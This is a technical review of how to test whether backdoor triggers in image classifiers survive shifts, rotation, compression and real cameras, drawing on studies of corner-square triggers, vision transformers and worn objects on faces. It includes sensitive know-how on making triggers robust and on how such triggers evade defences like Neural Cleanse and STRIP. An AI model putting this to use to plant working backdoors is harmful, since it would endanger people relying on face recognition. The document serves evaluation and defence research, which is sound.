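How the tester restores a cropped image to full size can matter as much as the crop. Suppose the tester keeps the bottom right 28 by 28 pixels, which include the whole square. Enlarging the crop to 32 by 32 pixels mainly tests a change of size, because the square widens to 3.4 pixels but stays within about 0.2 pixels of its original position on each axis. Padding the crop evenly on all sides mainly tests a change of position, because the square keeps its width but moves two pixels left and two up.

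*Lite-BD*'s preliminary test followed most transformations with their inverse. For example, it rotated an image by 15 degrees and then rotated it back. Any part of the trigger that stayed in the frame returned to its original place with resampled pixels. This is a reasonable way to try out a defence, but it doesn't measure whether a trigger works while rotated.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely as the quality setting falls. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that stronger compression substantially lowered the success of invisible triggers, and so did removing the fine detail directly. The effect depends heavily on the form of the trigger. In *GhostSplat* (2026), an attack on models that build 3D scenes from photographs, replacing a smooth trigger with a fine-grained one cut success after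 compression from 85% to 10%. A weaker version of the smooth trigger had trouble only at quality 10. Testing a single quality setting could therefore miss the point where a trigger fails. A test across several settings also needs to measure the model's performance on images without the trigger. *BadDet+* (2026), an attack on object detectors, still succeeded more than 60% of the time at quality 25 in one of its two attack settings, and the compression levels that weakened the attack had already begun to harm the detector's normal performance.

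Compression can also enter a test by accident when the code saves stamped images to disk. The pipeline in *Trembling triggers* saved them as JPEGs at quality 75. Skipping the compression changed attack success by only about one percentage point, but it might well have mattered more with a fainter trigger.

The same experiments found small peaks in attack success when the trigger moved by multiples of eight pixels. The paper suggests that JPEG blocks might be the cause. The final compression alone is unlikely to explain the peaks, since it made little difference, but the original photographs were already JPEG files. A tester who shifts the trigger in steps of eight could measure only the peaks and overstate the trigger's tolerance. Steps of one pixel avoid this and require little computation on a 32-pixel image.

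### Controls

Testers should also run the whole grid of tests, with the same stamped images, on a clean model that has the same design and training data. This shows how much damage each transformation does without a backdoor and exposes a trigger that misleads any model.

The second control is the base rate, which is how often the model gives the target label to transformed images without the trigger. This rate can be high. In *Trembling triggers*, a backdoored age-recognition model gave the target label to just under 85% of faces with the intact trigger and to more than 40% when the trigger was completely hidden. The original model was only about 55% accurate, and after the attack nearly all of its mistakes were the target label. Without this control, a tester might have concluded that the trigger still worked four times out of ten while completely hidden.

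A trigger known to survive the transformation is a useful third control. If it also fails, the tester should suspect the code or the range before drawing conclusions about the trigger under test. The control has to match both the transformation and its strength, because no trigger survives everything. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a symmetrical trigger had the same success rate after a left-right flip as before (about 96%), but shrinking and padding by four pixels cut it to 3.7%. Their corner square with varied training positions survived the four-pixel shrink, but its success dropped sharply when the shrink went beyond the range used in training.

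Making such a control brings back the problem of the black border. If the tester pads only the poisoned training images, the border becomes a second trigger, because every picture with a border is labeled "deer". The border is also much larger than the corner square. A 28-pixel picture in a 32-pixel frame leaves 240 of the 1,024 pixels black, while the square covers only nine. At test time each padded, stamped image contains both cues, so the tester can't tell from a 100% success rate which one the model is using.

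Padding the clean training images too, as Li and colleagues did, makes the border appear with all ten labels, so it no longer predicts "deer". On a trained model, the tester can compare fills by padding images that have no square, first with black and then with the average colour or a mirrored strip of the picture. A high target rate with black padding alone suggests that the model is responding to the border. The tester should also check whether the code applies zero padding before or after normalisation. Zero is black before normalisation but is the average colour afterwards, because normalisation usually subtracts that colour.

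Rotating a 32 by 32 image by 10 degrees inside its frame leaves a similar mark, four black triangles that cover about 7% of the picture, or eight times the area of the corner square. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation itself as a trigger in *Just Rotate it* and recognised that a model could learn the triangles instead. To prevent this, they rotated a larger area of each photograph and then cropped it to the normal size, so that real background filled the corners. However, this wouldn't bring back a corner trigger that had rotated out of the frame.

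### What to report

Each copy of this table covers one model, one trigger and one setting. The example is for the corner square trigger after a 10-degree rotation, with the results left blank.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, training seed 1 |
| Training augmentation | Pad and random crop, before stamping |
| Trigger | 3 by 3 pixels, bottom right, values 0 and 128, opaque |
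| Order | Stamp, rotate, normalise |
| Transformation | 10° clockwise about the centre, frame kept at 32 by 32 |
| Interpolation and fill | Bilinear, black |
| File compression | None (otherwise format and quality) |
| Trigger displacement | 3.6 pixels, or 1.2 trigger widths |
| Trigger left in frame | 23% of its area |
| Test images, target class excluded | ___ |
| Attack success before / after, with 95% intervals | ___ / ___ |
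| Target-label rate after, no trigger | ___ |
| Clean accuracy before / after | ___ / ___ |
| Clean model, stamped images: target-label rate after | ___ |
| Robust control trigger: attack success after | ___ |
| Models trained, with lowest and highest attack success after | ___ |

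## Why small shifts disable fixed triggers, and when they do not

Li and colleagues, whose corner square has been the running example, found in 2020 that a fixed trigger can stop working after moving a few pixels. A shorter version of their study, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), repeats the main results. Later experiments reproduced the effect with other triggers and networks, but some triggers easily survived being moved.

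### The corner-square experiments

Li and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. They measured the success rate with the square at different positions on the test images and found that the rate fell below 50% when the square moved two or three pixels.

A user who doesn't know where the trigger is can't move it alone, so they also flipped whole stamped images, or shrank and padded them. They tried this on a black and white corner square, on a faint version of it, and on a faint symmetrical trigger from the label-consistent attack, which stamps only images that already belong to the target class. Attack success rates, in per cent, were:

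| Trigger | Network | Unaltered | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | VGG-19 | 100 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Corner square | ResNet-34 | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Faint corner square | VGG-19 | 100 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Faint corner square | ResNet-34 | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Symmetrical trigger | VGG-19 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Symmetrical trigger | ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

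After a flip, the corner squares had no measurable effect. The remaining 1% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. VGG-19 misclassified 9% of flipped clean images, which would put 1% of the images in each of the nine wrong labels if the errors were spread evenly. Flipping made no difference to the symmetrical trigger because it looks the same in a mirror.

Shrinking images by two pixels disabled the triggers much less reliably than shrinking them by four. After a two-pixel shrink, one of the nine possible padding positions leaves the corner square almost exactly where it was, which may account for much of that trigger's remaining success rate of 15% to 23%.

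Clean accuracy fell modestly, by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points across the six models after flipping and by 2.5 to 4.3 points after shrinking by four pixels. VGG-19 with the corner square, for example, scored 91.9% on unmodified images, 91.0% on flipped ones and 87.6% on shrunken ones.

Li and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which the model's score for a label is most sensitive. On stamped images these were mainly the trigger's pixels, but after shrinking and padding they lay on the object in the photograph. The filter outputs that contributed most to the prediction after this change also closely resembled those for clean images. So the moved square seems to have had very little influence on the network, rather than raising the score for "deer" by slightly too little to change the prediction.

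### Noise and colour changes

Changing the square's pixel values weakened it far less than changing its position. Li and colleagues tested four noise settings on ResNet-34, and the square worked every time at all of them. Clean accuracy fell from 91% at the weakest setting, a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels, to 36% at the strongest, a standard deviation of 20. Even the faint square worked on 99.5% of images at the strongest setting.

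The sizes of the changes help explain this. The trigger is a nine-pixel pattern whose black and white pixels differ by 255 levels, or by 51 in the faint version, so it remains recognisable under noise of 20 levels. Telling a deer from a horse probably depends on much finer differences, which the same noise hides.

Random shifts of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation had even less effect. At the strongest setting, the corner square kept a success rate of 100% under all four, and clean accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 94.0%. The largest drop in success rate among the three triggers was from 98.7% to 92.6%, for the symmetrical trigger under brightness changes.

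This seems to conflict with the earlier result that darkening the square's grey pixels sharply cut its success, but the two tests differed. The earlier one changed only the trigger and darkened its grey pixels as far as black, which erased the pattern. The brightness test multiplied the whole picture by at least 0.6, so a white trigger pixel stayed at 153 or above and its black neighbours stayed at 0. Li and colleagues say they can't describe the exact relationship between a trigger's appearance and its success. Their colour results apply to mild changes to the whole picture and may not hold for every recolouring of the trigger.

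### How a convolutional network learns position

The training data partly explains the fragility. Li and colleagues stamped the square after augmentation, so it always appeared in the same place during training. The data therefore fit both the rule "a square anywhere means deer" and the rule "a square in the bottom right corner means deer". Clean photographs almost never contain the same square somewhere else, so hardly any training example favours one rule over the other.

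The design of a convolutional network gives some reason to expect it to learn the first rule. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so when the input shifts, the filter's output shifts with it. Many networks, including the ResNet family, then average each filter's final output over the whole image, which in theory discards position.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a convolutional network can still use position. They put the same image patch in either the top left or the bottom right of a picture, and a network with a single convolutional layer learned to tell the two apart perfectly, even though its last step kept only each filter's strongest response and discarded the location.

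The network gets this information from the edges of the picture. A 3 by 3 filter centred on an edge pixel reaches one pixel beyond the picture, where software usually fills in zeros. When the filter is centred on the outermost pixel of the corner square, it covers four trigger pixels and five zeros. If the square moves two pixels up and two left, five pixels of the photograph replace those zeros. A filter that has learned the first arrangement may respond weakly to the second.

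Kayhan and van Gemert also count how many of a filter's weights ever touch a given pixel. For a row of $n$ pixels and a filter of width $2k+1$, padded so that the output is as long as the input, the count for the pixel at position $a$ is

$$C(a) = \begin{cases} a + k & \text{if } a \le k \\ n - a + k + 1 & \text{if } a > n - k \\ 2k + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A filter of width three ($k = 1$) applies all three weights to an inner pixel but only two to a pixel at either end. In two dimensions, it applies nine weights to an inner pixel and four to a corner pixel. The network can therefore learn a filter that responds to a pattern near one edge but misses the same pattern near the opposite edge, because the weight needed to detect it is never applied to the pixels at that edge.

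A single small filter detects this only near the border, but stacked layers carry it inwards. To test how far, Kayhan and van Gemert added increasingly wide black margins around their images. ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with a margin of 128 pixels. BagNet-33, a network whose outputs each depend on an area only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border. No pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is more than 16 pixels from an edge, so a deep network can probably use position anywhere in the image.

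Kayhan and van Gemert's most relevant experiment for backdoors used pictures of the same size, 32 by 32 pixels, with a red and a green block of 4 by 4 pixels on black. The network had to classify each picture by whether red was to the left of green. Height didn't matter to the task, but in training one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A standard zero-padded network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement. When they swapped the heights, it scored 8.4%, so it had mostly learned height instead of colour order. The blocks are close to the corner square in size, and the square's position in the poisoned data was as reliable a cue as height was here.

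Changing the network's padding at the image border removed the effect. Accuracy was 89.7% on both test sets with padding wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, and 73.7% on both with padding that wraps around to the opposite side of the image.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) independently reached the same conclusion about padding, using a small network whose only task was to output position. The network could extract little position information without padding, more with one ring of zeros, and more still with two. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that this information survives the final averaging because the network encodes position by channel. Averaging discards where in the picture a filter responded, but if a filter responds only to squares near the bottom edge, a high average still shows that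 the square was there.

Networks also lose some tolerance to shifts when they reduce the resolution between layers. If a layer keeps every second value, moving the trigger by one pixel changes which of its pixels line up with the values kept. This might explain the small peaks that *Trembling triggers* found at shifts of eight pixels, since three such halvings space the kept values eight pixels apart. Kayhan and van Gemert found that blurring before each reduction made predictions more consistent when a picture moved, and that changing the padding also helped.

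None of these position experiments involved a backdoor. Li and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to train the corner-square backdoor in a network that can't use its borders and then move the square. The best supporting evidence is from *PASTA*, which repeated the shift test on a small convolutional network with random 3 by 3 triggers. It trained some models with the trigger in the top left and others with it in the centre, then tried all 900 positions. Success was high only at the training position and averaged around 10% overall. The centre triggers were as fragile as the corner ones, so a trigger doesn't have to touch the border to become tied to one position. But that network ended in two fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each location and can learn position without padding.

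### Training on varied positions

If a single training position causes the fragility, varying the position should reduce it. It did in the models that Li and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and shrunk images. In those models, the corner square worked every time under all the flips and shrinks in the table above, and the faint square worked at least 98.7% of the time. The most influential pixels in the saliency maps were now on the trigger, even after it had moved.

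This tolerance was limited to the range of changes used in training. As Li and colleagues widened that range from zero towards four pixels, the attack's success rate after a four-pixel shrink rose from about zero to nearly 100%. A test that stays within the training range will therefore make the trigger look more robust than it is. A tester who doesn't know the range should keep increasing the strength of the transformation until either the attack's success rate or the model's clean accuracy drops.

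Varying the trigger during training also requires more poisoned data. The label-consistent attack had stamped a quarter of the target class, or about 2.5% of the training set. With this variation, its success on VGG-19 fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on unaltered images, and it fell further as the range of shrinking grew. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of stamped images, each of which now showed the trigger differently. Too few stamped images may also be why ordinary augmentation nearly disabled the one-corner trigger in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Augmentation after stamping can make a backdoor more tolerant of changes or prevent the model from learning it properly, depending on how many stamped images there are.

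The backdoor in that VGG-19 model worked more often on shrunk images (97.2% after shrinking by two pixels) than on unaltered ones. Testing only unaltered images would have understated how often it worked.

*Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a different kind of trigger, FTrojan, which adds a faint pattern of medium and fine detail to the whole picture. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, shrinking and padding cut FTrojan's success rate from 100% to 10%, and cropping and enlarging had about the same effect. When the training set included transformed images, the success rate after either transformation rose to 99%.

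But the remedy didn't work for every trigger. Zhang and colleagues gave a BadNets patch the same kind of training, and it worked on only 22% of CIFAR-10 images after shrinking and padding, compared with 100% for Li and colleagues' square. They stamped 10% of the training images instead of 25%, but that probably isn't the main reason, because stamping 10% instead of 1% raised the patch's average success only from 62% to 68%. They suggest that training on a mixture of transformations can make a model adapt to one at the expense of the others. That would fit this case, since the patch worked 77% of the time after a 15-degree rotation.

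### Patterns that cover the whole picture

A small patch is only one kind of trigger, and *Poison Ink* compared seven kinds on VGG-19 models, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide. Training for all the models included transformed images, so the figures are not comparable with those in the first table in this section. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent on ImageNet, then on CIFAR-10.

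| Trigger | Shrink and pad | Rotate 15° | Crop and enlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 31 / 22 | 6 / 77 | 55 / 40 |
| Second picture blended in | 96 / 92 | 70 / 99 | 89 / 74 |
| Smooth stripes | 52 / 100 | 54 / 100 | 69 / 98 |
| Reflection of another scene | 99 / 90 | 92 / 93 | 92 / 94 |
| Faint checkerboard-like pattern | 54 / 10 | 1 / 68 | 1 / 9 |
| Changes to the lowest bit of pixel values | 11 / 15 | 1 / 16 | 1 / 17 |
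| Coloured outlines (*Poison Ink*) | 98 / 83 | 96 / 97 | 96 / 87 |

The lowest-bit trigger worked on only 15% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so its CIFAR-10 figures don't measure the effect of transformations. Every other trigger worked on more than 93% of unaltered images in both datasets, and flipping made almost no difference.

Large, soft patterns such as reflections did well, and very fine ones did badly, plausibly because the effect of a shift depends on its size relative to the pattern's detail. A two-pixel shift is large compared with a three-pixel square and can invert a fine checkerboard, but it barely alters a reflection with shapes dozens of pixels wide. This is a rough rule at best, and a ranking of triggers from one dataset may not hold on another. The stripes survived almost everything on CIFAR-10 but lost about half their success on ImageNet, and the patch did far better under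 rotation on the smaller images.

*Poison Ink*'s own trigger hides a faint colour along the outlines of objects in the picture. When the picture moves, the outlines move with it, and a crop leaves plenty of them in view. The trigger has no fixed position for the model to learn, and this helped. Even without special training, the trigger worked on 96% of CIFAR-10 images after rotation and 82% after cropping, though on only 40% after shrinking and padding.

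However, outlines are fine detail, which blurring removes. A 3 by 3 blur cut the trigger's success rate to 41% on CIFAR-10 but only to 90% on ImageNet, where the same blur is seven times smaller relative to the picture. Random noise left the success rate at about 89% on both.

Attackers also care whether people can see the trigger. Zhang and colleagues showed 30 volunteers pairs of clean and stamped images and asked which was clean. The volunteers were always right when the trigger was the patch, the blended picture, the stripes or the reflection, but did little better than guessing with the lowest-bit trigger and the coloured outlines. So among the older attacks, the triggers that survived transformations best were also easy to see. *Poison Ink* was designed to survive transformations while staying hard to see, and on the ImageNet subset it largely did.

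*GhostSplat*, the 2026 attack on models that build 3D scenes from photographs, helps separate the effect of a trigger's fineness from that of its position. Its trigger is a set of soft stripes across the whole image, and the attack succeeds when the attacker's object appears in the finished scene. On unaltered images, the stripes succeeded 90% of the time and a fine-grained pattern 80%. After JPEG compression the rates were 85% and 10%, and after blurring they were 90% and 25%. The comparison used only 20 scenes, but the gap after JPEG compression is far too large to be chance.

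The fine pattern was also five times fainter than the stripes, so the comparison changed both fineness and strength. Fineness still seems to matter, because the weaker stripes were only twice as strong as the fine pattern and failed only at the lowest JPEG quality. Special training seems to have contributed little, because a model trained without compressed or blurred images still scored 90% after compression and 85% after blurring. The robustness here came from the form of the pattern, whereas Li and colleagues had to get it from training.

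The soft stripes were still sensitive to position. They repeat about every 8 pixels in one direction and every 11 in the other. Shifting them by a quarter of a cycle, or two to three pixels, cut success from 96.5% to 19% over 200 scenes. Changing their spacing, as a real change of image size would, cut it to 1%. The training had included other patterns as examples to ignore, so some of this sensitivity may be deliberate. A tester who tried only compression, blur and resampling would still have judged this trigger robust.

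### Vision transformers

Vision transformers handle position differently from convolutional networks. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and compare all the patches with one another. *PASTA* tested how this affects a trigger that fills one patch. It trained the trigger at the centre of 224-pixel ImageNet pictures and tried it in each of the 196 patches. On average, a trigger that replaced the patch's pixels worked 99.3% of the time, and a faint one added to the existing pixels worked 79.8% of the time. The comparable averages for the convolutional network were around 10%.

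The first step of a transformer helps to explain this. It multiplies every patch by the same matrix $E$, so adding a trigger $t$ to the pixels $x_i$ of patch $i$ gives

$$E(x_i + t) = E x_i + E t$$

The trigger contributes the same $Et$ whichever patch it fills. (The model also adds a code for each patch's position, so the patches aren't fully interchangeable.)

But this holds only when the trigger moves by whole patches, and *PASTA* shifted its transformer triggers only in steps of 16 pixels. A shift of eight pixels would split the trigger between two patches, and a small rotation would spread it unevenly over several. The experiment therefore doesn't show that transformers tolerate the two- or three-pixel shifts that disabled the corner square. A camera or a resizing step is more likely to cause these small shifts than whole-patch ones.

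The tolerance also depended on the trigger's strength and training position. Making the faint trigger eight times stronger raised its average from 67% to 99%. When *PASTA* trained it in the top left corner instead of the centre, it worked well only in the same row and column of patches. In a separate comparison on four datasets, an ordinary BadNets patch worked on at least 97.8% of images at its training position but averaged only 1% to 15% over all positions, so transformers don't make every patch trigger movable. The BadNets averages might be low because the patch was trained in a corner, since *PASTA*'s corner-trained trigger worked well in so few other positions.

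*PASTA* trained its own trigger in several patches, and the attack success rate averaged between 97.7% and almost 100% over all positions on the four datasets. The trigger therefore works almost anywhere on the patch grid, but a moderate 5 by 5 blur nearly disabled it on one dataset.

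## Testing triggers with real objects and cameras

In a digital test, the tester decides exactly how the picture changes, but when the trigger is a real object, the camera makes several changes at once, and the tester can control or measure only some of them. Success rates in physical tests of backdoors have ranged from 0% to 100%. Much of that range seems to come from how varied the triggers were in training, and some from how difficult the testers made the photographs.

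### What a camera changes

A flat sticker of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears about

$$w \approx \frac{f\,W\cos\varphi}{Z}$$

pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $\varphi$ is the angle by which the sticker turns away from the camera. Suppose the sticker is 20 pixels wide when it faces the camera. At 45 degrees it shrinks to about 14 pixels, at double the distance to 10, and with both changes to 7. A trigger could survive either change alone and fail when they come together. The sticker also tapers, because its nearer edge looks longer. Rotation, scaling, shifting and shearing can't reproduce that shape, since they all keep parallel lines parallel.

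Many face-recognition systems find the face, crop it and resize it to a fixed width. This cancels most of the change in size but doesn't restore lost detail. If a face is 40 pixels wide in the photograph, a sticker a third as wide is about 13 pixels across. Enlarging the crop to 224 pixels wide stretches those 13 pixels across about 75. The crop can also cut off an object near the ear or neck, so the tester should save the exact picture that the classifier receives.

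Software tests of brightness usually multiply the whole picture by one number, but a real lamp can leave half of a sticker in shadow. Sunglasses used as a trigger reflect whatever is in front of them, and a trigger on cloth can fold. Movement and poor focus blur the trigger, and hair or a hand may cover part of it. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *BadCLIP++* that printing also causes uneven colours, rough edges and small differences in size. The phone or app then compresses the image file.

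### A test plan for classifiers

The first step is to separate the test photographs from the training photographs by using new people, a second copy of the object, and a different day, place and camera. If both sets show the same person on the same afternoon, the model may partly rely on the background or the light, and a high success rate is weak evidence that the trigger will work in photographs taken a week later.

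For testing a face recognition trigger on new wearers, the best choices are people whose ordinary photographs are in the training data but who never wear the trigger there. The model has no correct label for a complete stranger, so the tester can't measure clean accuracy on them.

At every setting, the tester photographs each person with the trigger, with a similar object, and with neither. The photographs with neither object give the base rate and the clean accuracy. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the photographs with the similar object show whether the backdoor responds only to that pair or to anything dark across the eyes.

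The tests start from a reference condition, such as a person facing the camera one metre away in even light. The tester then changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. The values below are starting points, and the actual ranges should be based on conditions where the system will be used.

| Factor | Values to try | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m | Trigger width in pixels |
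| Viewing angle | 0°, then 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° left, right, up and down | Angle, and whether the face detector still works |
| Sideways tilt | 0°, then 15° and 30° either way | Angle after any automatic straightening |
| Light | Even, dim, from one side, from behind | Light-meter reading |
| Blur | Still, slow movement, fast movement | Shutter speed |
| Occlusion | None, a quarter or half of the trigger | Share still visible |
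| Bending | Flat, curved, folded | Close-up of the object |
| Printing | Two printers | Measured size and colours |
| Compression | Camera's file, then the app's upload | Format and quality |

The next tests combine conditions. Four distances, 17 viewing angles, four kinds of light and three levels of occlusion already make 816 settings per person, which is too many to photograph. The tester can instead draw combinations at random from the conditions in which the system will be used and photograph each person under, say, 40 of them.

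With ten people that makes 400 photographs, but not 400 independent results, because a trigger that works on one photograph of a person is likelier to work on the next. A rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs, $m$ the number per person, and $\rho$ the correlation between results from the same person. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the 400 photographs carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. For an observed success rate of 80%, the 95% Wilson interval widens from 76–84% to 66–89%. Success rates for each person belong in the results too.

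When a photographed trigger fails, the tester can look for the cause by pasting the original digital trigger over it, warped to the same position, size and shape. If the model then outputs the target label, blur, lighting or printing probably changed the trigger's pixel values too much. If it doesn't, the trigger's geometry is the more likely cause.

### Seven objects on ten faces

The most thorough test of this kind was on face recognition. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects as triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs with one phone, indoors and outdoors, including 535 without a trigger.

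They took three networks already trained on faces and retrained the last two layers to recognise the volunteers. For each object, 25% of the training set consisted of photographs of people wearing it, relabelled with the target's name. They tested the attack on the remaining photographs of that object. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in per cent, then the clean accuracy, both averaged over all ten possible targets.

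| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100 / 98 | 98 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 81 / 94 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 58 / 89 | 85 / 63 |

Apart from the earrings, only white tape on DenseNet fell below 90%. The earrings' 85% on DenseNet is weak evidence that the trigger worked, because the model's clean accuracy was low. Wenger and colleagues found that models trained on earrings tended to give ordinary faces the target label. If all of DenseNet's mistakes were of this kind, it would give people other than the target the target label about 41% of the time when they wore no earrings.

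The success rates are all slightly inflated. Models without a backdoor scored 10%, probably because the count included photographs of the target person. Excluding those photographs would hardly change a rate of 98%, but it would lower the earrings' rate on VGG16 from 69% to about 66%.

To make up for their small dataset, Wenger and colleagues randomly flipped both clean and poisoned training photographs left to right, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, and shifted them by up to 10% of their width and height, or about 22 pixels. Each object therefore appeared at many positions and angles during training, whereas the corner square of Li and colleagues always sat in one place. Wenger and colleagues didn't train a version without this augmentation, so it's unclear how much of the attack's success it explains.

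The test was also fairly easy because it used the same ten people as the training, and the random split could put photographs from one session in both the training and test sets. In a smaller follow-up, Wenger and colleagues filmed participants wearing the bandana in a new setting with a different phone, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the faces extracted from the video. This tested the backdoor in new sessions, but still on people the model had been trained on.

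The backdoors also worked in larger systems. When the volunteers were ten of the 75 people in the training data, four of the six objects other than earrings still worked at least 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape.

### Why the earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues attribute the earrings' poor performance as a trigger to their position. Size is an unlikely explanation, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the models' decisions also showed that even the models trained with the earring trigger relied mainly on the face.

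The researchers moved the trigger objects and trained new models to test whether position mattered. On VGG16, earrings edited onto the middle of the face had a 99% success rate. Moving the bandana to the neck lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. In another set of models, the success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face.

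ResNet50 showed the same pattern, but DenseNet fit it less well. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck worked 100% of the time and the bandana 95%, although clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. Retraining only the last two layers may also have contributed to the position effect. The earlier layers had learned to identify faces and may pass on little information about ears and necks. A network trained from scratch might not have this limitation.

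These experiments also differ from the shift tests on the corner square because each new position had its own newly trained model. The results therefore show where a model can learn a trigger, but not whether a finished backdoor still responds when someone moves the object.

### Image artefacts and lookalike objects

Wenger and colleagues also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs, without changing the models. They used blur kernels up to size 40 and noise with a standard deviation of up to 60. Attacks using the sunglasses and bandana still had high success rates even when clean accuracy had visibly dropped. For some of the other objects, attack success and clean accuracy declined roughly together. These results match the digital results for bold triggers, but the researchers used software to add the artefacts and tested each one separately.

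A backdoor that tolerates changes in its trigger's appearance can also respond to other objects. The team photographed people in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The same accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor about 20% of the time on average. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one set it off.

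That precision depended on the clean data. Three of the volunteers wore glasses in their ordinary photographs, so the training set included correctly labeled faces with glasses. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. An auditor who tests a suspect face model with common accessories might therefore find a physical backdoor without knowing its trigger.

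### Four defences against the worn objects

Wenger and colleagues ran four published defences on the models backdoored with the six more successful trigger objects. Neural Cleanse is a scanner that searches for a small pattern that could act as a trigger. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned training images that produce unusual activity inside the network. STRIP blends each incoming picture with clean ones and flags it if the predicted label hardly changes.

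The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected and the percentage of poisoned or triggered images that the other defenses detected.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
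| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |

Neural Cleanse caught 10 of 60 models, with ten models per object. Activation Clustering had a false-positive rate of 58% to 74%, so it flagged clean photographs at least as readily as poisoned ones. Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures flagged, then retraining, lowered attack success by less than two percentage points. STRIP missed most triggered photographs when set to allow a 5% false-positive rate.

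According to the researchers, this happens because real objects resemble things the network already recognises. Clean and triggered faces produced similar internal activity, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, which undermines the two methods that look for a difference. Blending also hides a bandana more thoroughly than it hides a block of bright pixels, which removes the signal that STRIP relies on.

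The heavy poisoning may also have contributed. The data covered ten people and a quarter of it was poisoned, so poisoned images made up about 77% of the photographs under the target's name, assuming equal numbers of clean photographs per person. A method that looks for a few odd images within a class would work poorly there with any trigger. Running the same defences on a digital square in the same face models would have separated the two explanations.

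### New people and harder scenes

Chen and colleagues tested their 2017 face-recognition backdoor on five friends wearing real glasses. The team photographed each friend from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and from the same number in a pair of reading glasses, making 50 photographs in all. For each test, the model's training data contained no photographs of the person being tested, but the poisoned part included photographs of the other four friends and edited pictures of other faces.

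The results differed sharply between people. With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked in all five photographs of two friends. For the other three, they never reached 100% success, even with 200 poisoned pictures. The reading glasses did worse, but with 80 or more poisoned pictures they worked in at least one photograph of each person. Some successful photographs were taken at such an extreme angle that they showed almost nothing of the glasses but the side.

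Five photographs per person are too few to estimate precisely how often the trigger works. Five successes out of five give a 95% interval of about 57% to 100%, and one out of five gives 4% to 62%. The study does show convincingly that a worn object can work as a trigger on a new face.

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, criticised the Wenger study for near-ideal conditions, with people facing the camera at a suitable distance and test photographs much like the training ones. They compared easy scenes with hard ones that mixed changes in distance, angle, rotation and light. Their triggers were a 6 cm black square, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses, all worn on real faces. They trained each backdoor once without any special changes and once with random changes to the triggered pictures that imitated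 those of a camera. Average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Trigger | Unvaried training, easy scenes | Unvaried training, hard scenes | Varied training, easy scenes | Varied training, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91 | 5 | 99 | 78 |
| Square on chin | 87 | 10 | 97 | 75 |
| Triangle | 96 | 11 | 97 | 82 |
| Glasses | 96 | 9 | 100 | 79 |

Each average covers five models with different targets, and each setting had 20 photographs. For the forehead square in hard scenes, results for single models ranged from 0% to 25% without varied training and from 65% to 90% with it. The differences between models are far too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of training. The hard scenes changed angle, distance and light together, so the results can't be used to tell which of them made the trigger less effective.

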